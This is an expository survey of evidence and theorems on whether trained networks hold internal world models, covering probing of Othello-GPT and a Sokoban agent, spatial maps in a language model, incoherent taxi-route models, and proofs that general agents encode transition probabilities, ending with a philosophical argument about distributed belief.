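To test whether the network used its internal model of the board, Li and colleagues altered that model. For one square in a partly played game, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different disc there. They repeated this in each later layer because the network otherwise tended to restore the original disc. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

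Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without changes to the activations. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have learned what to predict by seeing that board in training. The predictions in these cases contained an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the changes.

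Nanda and colleagues did the same with a single addition in each layer:

`x′ = x + αw`

Here w is the linear probe's set of weights for one answer about one square, such as "E6 is mine", and α sets the strength of the change. The change produced 0.10 errors instead of 2.72, and erasing a disc produced 0.02 instead of 2.73. Adding a fixed list of numbers involves almost no calculation, so it is hard to credit the probe with the result.

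*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of test risks circular reasoning. The test counts a network as having a model if its behaviour changes suitably when someone alters the supposed model. But an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that behaves well under enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Assuming that a network will respond consistently is therefore close to assuming that it has the model.

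The objection applies to anyone who takes the consistency for granted, but Li and colleagues measured it, and the network could have failed the test by continuing to predict moves for the original board. They can't conclude that the network would respond as well to changes that nobody tried. Richens and colleagues also point out that when researchers train a probe with labels, the model may be in the agent, in the probe or in both together. Li and colleagues chose the squares and the three labels themselves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reduced this dependence on researchers' choices by training seven language models on Othello and matching the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

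### From the board to the rules

Richens and colleagues distinguish a representation of the present state from a model that predicts the effects of actions. Papers on Othello often call both a "world model". *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), for instance, uses the term for any internal representation from which the hidden state can be reconstructed. The experiments so far show that a network's internal representation of the board influences which moves it predicts. This falls short of a world model if a world model must carry information about the effects of actions.

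There is some evidence about how the network updates that board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction in the activations for "this disc has just flipped". Subtracting it reduced the errors, measured against the board without the flip, from 1.69 to 0.49. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network first updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it.

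That description fits the end of the game less well. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may be able to use simpler cues. It also still uses its internal board, since altering that board late in the game changed the predictions almost as reliably as it did earlier. Millière and Buckner cite work suggesting that the network tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but together are usually right, rather than with a single procedure.

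Chawla and colleagues tested how general the board representation is by training networks on two games at once. One variant of Othello flips only the outermost two enclosed discs, and another removes the enclosed discs. Adding a direction from one game's probe changed the predictions in the other game nearly as well as adding one from that game's own probe. They also mixed ordinary Othello with a version that scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical, but a single rotation in each layer raised this to 0.98. Fitting a rotation to random directions gave only 0.68. The network had learned the same arrangement for both versions, regardless of which token named which square.

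In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules of Othello in Othello-GPT. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied squares, those that enclosed no discs, and those that only the opponent could have made. Othello-GPT gave illegal moves a total probability of about 7% or less throughout the game. This is consistent with its 0.01% error rate, which counts only the most probable move.

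Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. In random pairs of one illegal and one legal move, the illegal move scored as more suspicious about 68% of the time, or 75% after they split the activations into separate features. They left interventions to later work, so it isn't yet clear whether the network uses the information about legality that their probes detected.

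### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Othello-GPT learned from random games, in which looking ahead would not have helped it, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it does so. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes around walls onto four targets. Looking ahead is essential because one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Kirsh thought a creature would have to represent alternative courses of action for this kind of task.

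*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent that had learned to play Sokoban. Agents of this design solve more levels when they get extra time to compute, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it. Bush and colleagues required a planning agent to form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does.

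The researchers guessed that the agent might hold a plan square by square. One linear probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Each probe had only 160 weights and used only the activations at that square's position in the network, yet both did far better than similar probes given the puzzle itself.

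When drawn on the grid, the probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent began with a promising but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 more rounds of internal computation, the probes' outputs became steadily more accurate predictions of what it later did.

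A network could also carry information about its future moves because it has fixed habits. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction pointing onto the long one. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added directions from random probes.

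| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied enormously between repetitions, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer. The plans also appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from waiting.

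This is good evidence that a model-free agent can form plans and act on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a better route replaces a bad one. The probes also decoded only what the agent was going to do and where the boxes would go, so they don't show that it could predict the effect of an arbitrary push. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

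### Maps in a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a grid written as text, with one token per square, and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes.

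Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify what was on each square from a middle layer's activations just before the model began writing out its reasoning. A nonlinear probe correctly identified roughly 70% of squares. On 11-by-11 grids, it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. They call the result a "cognitive map", but it was blurred, because the probe labelled several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal and often missed walls. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were still less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

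Arghal and colleagues next tested whether the model's moves were optimal on the map decoded from it. On average, 82.5% were, compared with about 87% on the real grid. They suggest that the percentage was lower on the decoded map because they had reduced each blurred position to a single square.

The model's mistakes are more informative. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. An agent acting sensibly on false beliefs would be expected to show the same pattern. Some of these moves must have been right on the decoded map by chance, though, because two of the four directions often lead to the goal equally fast.

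After the model had reasoned in writing, the probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The first seven moves were readable in only 3.8% of cases, but guessing would succeed in about 0.006%.

The interventions gave a less favourable result. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the positions they had tested had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is much like showing the model another grid. The map the probes read may therefore be a by-product.

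An internal map was also less necessary for this model than an internal board was for Othello-GPT. The prompt contained the whole grid, and the model could refer back to it at each step, as Benedetta could with the signs in the metro. Othello-GPT received only the moves and had to infer the board from them.

### Good predictions from incoherent maps

A network can predict very well and still have a poor model of what it predicts. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model has recovered the rules completely if its set of possible next steps is always exactly right, but shows that a model that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of them. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column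 at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore proposed two tests of what the model allows further ahead in a sequence. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. For instance, two taxi routes that end at the same corner should leave the driver with the same choices. If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that distinguish those states.

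Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Their data covered 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Probes also seemed to recover the taxi's current location from the activations. But the models did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

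In the theories of belief described earlier, a rational agent's beliefs must be consistent. The taxi models fail an equivalent condition, since no real city could have the streets that their routes imply. But the researchers assembled the map of those streets from the models' outputs, so the models themselves may contain only many local patterns that worked well on ordinary trips, not one faulty map.

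How well a network models the board in Othello depends heavily on its training data. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. A network trained on random games didn't have these problems. Li and colleagues had already found that the board was harder to read from the championship network, with at least 9.4% of squares misread, compared with 1.7% for the random-game network. Random games cover many more unusual positions than expert games, but there were also far more of them (20 million against about 140,000), so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

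In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues applied a similar idea to physics. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits, then gave it small amounts of new information and examined how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have tended towards solutions based on Newton's forces. The model predicted orbits very accurately but showed no such tendency. The law they derived from its force predictions made no physical sense.

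Kepler described the planets' paths accurately before Newton explained them, so one could say the network had learned Kepler's kind of model. Such a model can predict more of the same orbits, but not what happens under new conditions. The researchers also found that models that did better on tests of this kind were better at learning new tasks that relied on the world model in question. More data doesn't necessarily help. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that the forces failed to emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens. It argues that a network's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some solutions over others, guide which model it learns.

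Akarsh Kumar and colleagues offer a more general explanation in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared networks that produced the same image, some from an open-ended evolutionary search and others from ordinary gradient training, and found that their internal organisation was very different. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce fractured representations, in which what should be one piece of information is split into separate and redundant parts. These parts also become entangled, so that behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

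If they are right, two networks with the same policy can differ greatly in how well they cope with a change. The many local rules in Othello-GPT look like fracturing, but the board representation that Chawla and colleagues' networks shared between games looks like the opposite. Ordinary training therefore sometimes lets a network use one representation for several purposes.

### How close these representations come to sentences

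The direction for "E6 is mine" in Othello-GPT is close to an explicit representation. It is a distinct component of the network's state, it has one particular content, and changing it changes the predicted moves accordingly. It therefore meets the causal condition in Smith's hypothesis. It hardly meets his readability condition, because nobody would naturally read a list of 512 numbers as a statement about a square without first training a probe. The same is largely true of the directions for the Sokoban agent's planned moves. Researchers have established that GPT-OSS-20B's activations carry a rough map, but not that the model uses it.

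These representations are more like the memory cell that stood for wet ground than like McCarthy's premises. Othello-GPT represents which of three states each of the 64 squares is in. The experiments don't show that it can also represent "either E6 or F5 is mine" or the general rule that enclosed discs flip. What it has learned of that rule is spread over many partial rules in its weights, so nobody can replace it by editing one item, as they could with a flight time in a knowledge base.

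Other transformers have something closer to the structure of a sentence. The premise `at(car, home)` means something different from `at(home, car)`, so an agent that uses it must keep track of which name fills which place. Millière and Buckner describe language models that mark a thing and its attributes with matching vectors, which lets the models track which attributes belong to which thing. They also describe a transformer that learned to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, such as a = b and b = 5, for any variables. Philosophers still disagree about whether mechanisms like these amount to a language of thought.

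## Theorems on what a capable agent must contain

Researchers have to repeat their probes and interventions for every new network. A theorem that any agent with certain abilities must have a world model could be more general. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2025. It concerns only an agent's policy, so it covers trained networks, knowledge bases and anything else that chooses actions in pursuit of goals.

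### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

In the theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. The agent always knows the current state and has at least two actions available. The probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, written `P_ss′(a)`, is fixed. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities whose errors stay within a known limit.

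The agent receives a goal, and its policy deterministically maps that goal and the history so far to an action. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n simple goals to be achieved in order, and n is called its depth. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as requiring a maintenance robot to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

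The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy has. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve some goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that taking the motorway from a certain junction leads to a jam 30% of the time. An examiner asks the agent to take the motorway from the junction ten times, and either start by turning left and meet at most k jams in total, or start by turning right and meet more than k. The first turn doesn't affect the traffic and only commits the agent to one of the alternatives, so a competent agent should pick the more likely one.

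| k | Chance of at most k jams | Chance of more than k jams | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

A perfect agent turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. The examiner doesn't know the true chance of a jam, but can find this switch by trying each k in turn, and so estimates the chance as 3/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 2, 3 or 4, which would give an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the examiner a complete model of the environment. The agent never has to make the journeys, because the examiner uses only the agent's first action in response to each goal.

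### How accurate the model must be

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (taking the motorway from the junction and arriving somewhere), and the opening turn adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. If P is the true probability and P̂ the examiner's estimate, then:

`|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )`

The limit is loosest when P is 0.5. With a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is then within about 0.24 of the truth at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. With a failure rate of 0.9, it is still within 0.07 at depth 1,001. An agent with even a modest chance of achieving each very long goal must therefore have a policy that closely reflects the environment's probabilities.

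Rare events are an exception. If an accident has a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions at that depth while acting as though the accident never happens.

The theorem establishes nothing useful about agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better, because such agents can act perfectly without a world model. Suppose an agent always picks the action most likely to bring about a desired state at the next step. If it picks the motorway over a side road, an observer learns that the motorway is at least as likely to lead to that state, but both probabilities could be 1% or both could be 99%.

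The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that has learned a single task, such as a Q-learning agent that always drives to the same airport, because it applies only to agents that can handle many different goals. For these agents, Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path", and they present this as an answer to Brooks, who held that a robot could use the world as its own model. Developers can still train a general agent by a model-free method, but if they succeed, its policy will contain the information that a model would have supplied.

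### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The possible outcomes of an action had an average probability of at least 0.2, so an error of 0.034 indicates a fairly good model.

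The agents failed some goals completely at every depth and with every amount of training, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still worked, which suggests that it can recover an accurate model from an agent that does well on average, even if the agent does badly on some goals.

These agents, however, were model-based. The experiment therefore shows that an examiner can recover a model an agent already has from its actions alone, but not that a model emerges in an agent that wasn't designed to have one.

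### The good regulator theorem

An older result seems to reach much the same conclusion. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as Watt's governor.

Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to the same state in the same way each time. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed set of responses as a model of the system. But the response can be the same for every state. If the motorway gives the most predictable arrival times in all weather, the best regulator takes the motorway every day. Under Conant and Ashby's interpretation, this policy would count as a model of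 the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

The newer theorem avoids this problem because the examiner varies the goal. An agent that always turned left would succeed only 3% of the time when k is 0, whereas turning right would succeed 97% of the time, so the agent would have a very high failure rate.

### Uneven competence

The theorem's most demanding condition is that one failure rate must hold for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small share of those goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some agents cannot meet this condition at every depth. The result covers agents that choose without randomness, fall short of the best possible policy, and consider only the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent will exceed it on some goal if the goals are deep enough. An examiner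 therefore can't keep improving the estimates just by giving such an agent deeper goals.

Lu and colleagues instead give a guarantee for one transition at a time. They use goals for which the best chance of success depends only on that transition, and require the agent to fail at them less than half the time. An agent might therefore qualify as having an accurate model of the motorway junction while being very wrong about the rest of the city. Their procedure checks its result against the transition's true probability, so it can test an agent in a known environment but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

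### Random choices and hidden states

Two other conditions are that the agent never acts randomly and always knows the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both conditions.

An agent that chooses between left and right by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, whatever k is. Since no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, this agent's failure rate on these goals is never above 0.5, yet its choices carry no information. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker for agents that may act randomly. With P at 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within 0.12 of P at depth 101, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never acts randomly.

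The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the test goals have no deadline. After its first turn, the agent can wander at random until it has taken the motorway from the junction ten times, and no policy has a better chance of success. The agent needs knowledge of the environment only to choose its first turn.

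The goals in this version concern the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so no examiner could recover those probabilities from the policy. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

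Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act randomly. The examiner can ask the agent to choose between a run of jams and a run of clear journeys. If the chance of a jam is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers a bet on three clear journeys in a row (34%) to a bet on one jam (30%), but prefers the bet on one jam to a bet on four clear journeys in a row (24%). From these two choices, the examiner can infer that the probability of a jam is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

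### Average performance and predictions of what the agent will see

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of test goals, and also allows random choices. When the agent can see every state, an examiner can again estimate the transition probabilities, but the guaranteed limit applies to the average error over all combinations of state, action and next state. Part of this limit shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The rest is always larger than the agent's average shortfall, the proportion by which its chance of success falls below the best possible.

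The guarantee is therefore informative only for agents that do very well on the tests. If the average shortfall is 0.1, the upper bound on the average error stays above 0.1 however many attempts the goals include. In an environment with 20 states, guessing a probability of zero for every transition would give an average error of only 0.05, because most next states are unlikely.

When states are hidden, Nayebi's tests concern what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. For example, it might bet on whether the next road sign will warn of a delay if it takes the motorway. A perfect agent's bet shows only whether the probability of a warning is above or below 50%. Nayebi proved that even perfect bets on every such question can leave the probabilities undetermined, by giving two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets.

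A different kind of bet can recover them. The agent chooses between betting on the delay and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the delay to a 25% lottery but prefers a 35% lottery to the delay, the chance of a delay is around 0.3. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most:

`2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)`

With ten lotteries, a perfect agent allows a typical error of at most 0.05. An average shortfall of just 0.01 raises this to 0.15.

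The three sets of assumptions differ as follows.

| | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choices | never random | may be random | may be random |
| Required success | on every goal up to a given depth, with δ below 1 | on every goal up to a given depth, with δ below 0.5 | on average over the test goals |
| Hidden states | not allowed | allowed, if goals concern the true states | allowed, if tests concern future observations |
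| What an examiner can recover | transition probabilities | transition probabilities | transition probabilities if nothing is hidden; otherwise the chances of future observations, from lottery bets |

An examiner who recovers every transition probability exactly still cannot work out some facts about the environment. Suppose the motorway and the side road are each jammed on half of all days. A driver who meets a jam on the motorway may want to know whether the side road would have been clear. The two roads might always jam on the same days or always on opposite days, and the probability of a jam on each would be the same either way. Nayebi proved that transition probabilities generally don't determine what would have happened under a different action, except in an environment where nothing happens by chance.

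The transition probabilities also don't generally show how features of a single state affect one another. If rain and slow traffic tend to occur together, the probabilities may not show which causes the other. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem does show that an agent must contain a causal model, but it assumes the agent can cope with changes to the environment itself, not just new goals.

### What an agent must remember

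The theorems about transition probabilities treat the agent as a black box. Related results concern its memory, so they come closer to a claim about what is inside the agent.

Suppose an agent hears a traffic report while driving and later reaches a junction that looks the same whatever the report was. One report makes a jam 75% likely and another makes it 25% likely. If the agent's memory is the same after both reports, it must bet the same way in both cases. Nayebi's memory theorem implies that, if the two cases are equally common, such an agent's chance of success is on average at least a third below the best possible. An agent that does better must retain some information about which report it heard.

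Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a similar result for agents that have to work out which of several environments they are in. If two environments call for different actions in the same state, any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with different memory in each. The agent's memory need not differ between two environments that have different traffic patterns but the same best actions.

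These results establish very little about what the memory contains. A single bit could be enough to separate the two reports. Yamin and colleagues can recover transition probabilities from the memory only by also assuming that it is good enough to predict how well the agent could do at extra goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next step. This amounts to assuming that the memory already contains much of a world model.

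### A table that satisfies the theorem

Suppose a table listed the right action for every combination of goal and history. An agent that only looked up rows in it would have a failure rate of zero. An examiner could find the rows about the junction, see where the action changes from right to left, and work out the chance of a jam. Yet no row contains a probability, and the agent never predicts anything.

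The table contains a world model, but only implicitly, because the information about jams is spread over many rows that the agent never combines.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise concludes that Richens and Everitt's causal theorem leaves open whether the model is represented inside the agent at all. It also notes that the examiner has to know the agent's goal. A driver who takes the side road might expect a jam on the motorway or just like the scenery, and the examiner can't always tell which from behaviour alone. For the same reason, these results differ from Savage's theorem, which assigns an agent probabilities that fit its choices, whether or not they fit the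 world.

In one passage, Richens and colleagues go further and say that a sufficiently general agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of them. But the theorem only shows that the information is in the weights. The examiner needs the agent's answers to many different goals, and the whole set of answers depends on the weights. While the agent handles one goal, its activations need only determine one action, so the theorem doesn't imply that a probe could find the chance of a jam in the activations during any particular journey.

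### Ruling out tables by their size

An obvious reply is that no real agent could be such a table. In the experiment's 20-state environment, there could be up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ histories of just ten actions, and the table would need a row for each history under every goal. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) make this reply informally in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, and add that an agent must instead encode how each feature of its situation affects the value of each action, for example that rain makes walking less attractive.

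*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* quantifies the first part of the reply. Under the best possible compression, an entry that appears in a fraction q of a table's cells takes log₂(1/q) bits. If the five actions are equally common, a table of 2 × 10¹⁵ histories needs about 13,000 terabytes. A shorter program that gives the right action for every history can't be such a table.

The calculation excludes only programs that store every input alongside its output. As the discussion under the post noted, a program could first reduce the input to a short code and then look up the code. The post's author agreed that only the number of distinct outputs can be used to rule out tables in every part of a program. An agent with five actions has only five distinct outputs, so that test excludes almost nothing. The second part of Adlam and colleagues' reply therefore doesn't follow from the first. An agent too small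 to be a complete table might still consist of many smaller tables and rough rules, none of which encodes the effect of rain in general.

A table also needs far fewer rows to cover the goals in the proof than to cover the full set of goals. With ten attempts, there are ten values of k for each of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Random wandering is good enough after the first turn, so a table of 20,000 first turns would do as well as any policy on all of these goals.

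But even this small table has a pattern. For each combination, the answers are "right" up to some value of k and "left" from then on, so a programmer could replace the ten rows with the number at which they change. That number, divided by ten, is the examiner's estimate of the probability. Compressing the table this way turns it into a list of transition probabilities, which is close to an explicit world model. This is probably the best reason to expect an agent with limited storage to contain something like a model, but it isn't a proof, because training doesn't always find the shortest program and a large network has room for a lot of repetition.

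### Ruling out tables by their robustness

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* places these arguments within Scott Garrabrant's wider question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The post provisionally describes an agent's structure as a world model, a planner that uses the model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select among those outcomes. According to the post, the implication is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined its main terms precisely enough for it to be true or false.

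An agent can succeed in a narrow range of environments without any of the three parts. A robot that always follows the left-hand wall will get out of every maze that has no loops, without a map or a plan. The post therefore considers agents that succeed in many environments. To exclude tables, it proposes either limiting the length of the agent's program or continually enlarging the set of environments, since a finite table will eventually lack the rows it needs.

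A short argument makes the second idea precise. Suppose a finite table has a default action for any situation it doesn't list, and the environment grows without end, adding new starting points and goals. Eventually the agent takes the default action in every new case. In the long run, its total success can't grow faster than that of an agent that always takes the default action. So an agent can't be a table if its total success grows faster than that of every agent that always takes the same action.

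If this agent runs on a machine with a fixed number of internal states, it must return to states it has already been in. It has to take each of at least two actions in infinitely many cases, and it has too few states to treat every case separately. But a machine that only separated inputs ending in 0 from inputs ending in 1 would also have this structure. The argument shows that a robust agent responds to some pattern in its inputs, which is much weaker than showing that it has a world model or a planner. The argument also depends on success in an endless series of environments. Researchers can test an agent in only a finite number of them, and a large enough lookup table could pass all of those tests.

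The taxi-route models discussed earlier show that a network can be much more than a lookup table and still lack a coherent model. They could not have been complete tables of routes, yet they implied an impossible map and failed when given detours. They are not a counterexample to the theorem, because an agent that fails so badly on new tasks doesn't meet its conditions.

An agent that stores an estimate of the chance of a jam could make exactly the same choices as an agent that is only a table. To find out whether a capable agent stores such an estimate, a researcher would therefore have to change something inside it. If the agent is only a table, editing one row changes its answer to one goal. If it uses a single stored estimate for every decision about the junction, raising that estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 would move the switch from 3 jams to 6 for goals with ten attempts, and from 6 to 12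 for goals with twenty.

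## Whether a trained network has separate beliefs

An agent has something much like an ordinary belief if it stores one estimate of the chance of a traffic jam and uses it for every decision about the junction. The estimate is a single state, about one thing, that can influence many different actions. If a network spreads the same information over all its weights, it is less clear that it has a belief about the motorway. In 1990 three philosophers argued that such a network has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, and that people have none either if human memory works the same way.

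### What everyday psychology assumes

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) treated folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, as a theory that could turn out to be false. In their view, it assumes "propositional modularity", the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause actions and other beliefs.

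Beliefs are "functionally discrete" if a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

A discrete belief can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief alone would have been enough to lead him to that conclusion. Folk psychology assumes there is a fact about whether he used one of them, the other or both.

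The logical agent's stored sentences fit this description exactly, because someone can delete one and keep the rest, and the agent can list the ones it used.

### Two networks that judged statements about animals

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen statements such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, connected by 68 weights. Each hidden unit and the output unit also had a bias, a fixed number that it added to its input. The first eight digits of the network's input stood for the animal and the last eight for the property, so the input for "Dogs have fur" was `11000011 00001111`.

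Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true statements and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. Network B had the same training, with "Fish have eggs" as an extra true statement. Adding that statement to a knowledge base would change it by one sentence, but the two networks differed in many weights, and no identifiable part of Network B held the new statement.

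Their argument runs as follows:

1. Folk psychology takes beliefs to be discrete, meaningful states, each of which can cause some thoughts and actions while staying idle in others.
2. In a network like A, no discrete part represents any one proposition. Each weight helps to store many propositions, and each answer depends on many weights.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition, rather than another, caused an answer.
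4. If such networks are the best account of human belief and memory, nothing in people matches what folk psychology means by a belief, so there are no beliefs.

They defended only this conditional and took no position on whether human memory works like Network A. The networks also have to be theories of thinking itself. If they only describe how a brain carries out a more conventional program, that program could still contain discrete beliefs.

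The last step relies on a judgement about when a theory's failure shows that its objects do not exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but not that the planets did not exist. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule that separates these cases. They thought the states of their networks were so unlike beliefs that phlogiston was the better comparison.

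They supported this by pointing out that folk psychology generalises about everyone who believes that dogs have fur, treating them as alike in one respect and making predictions on that basis. But countless networks could store the same information even though their weights share no feature that anyone could describe in terms of units and connections.

Network A also gave the right answers to two statements that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". The input code may provide a simple explanation. For dogs and cats, every true statement has at least four 1s in the digits for the property, and every false one has fewer. For fish it is the other way round. A network could use this one rule to get all sixteen statements right, as well as the two new ones and even "Fish have eggs". A network that had learned the rule would have no separate record of each fact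 because it would not need one. The example is therefore weak evidence about networks that have to learn millions of unrelated facts.

### Replies to the argument

Ramsey and colleagues discussed the possibility that a network stores propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. For comparison, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. They conceded that finding such a hidden code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one.

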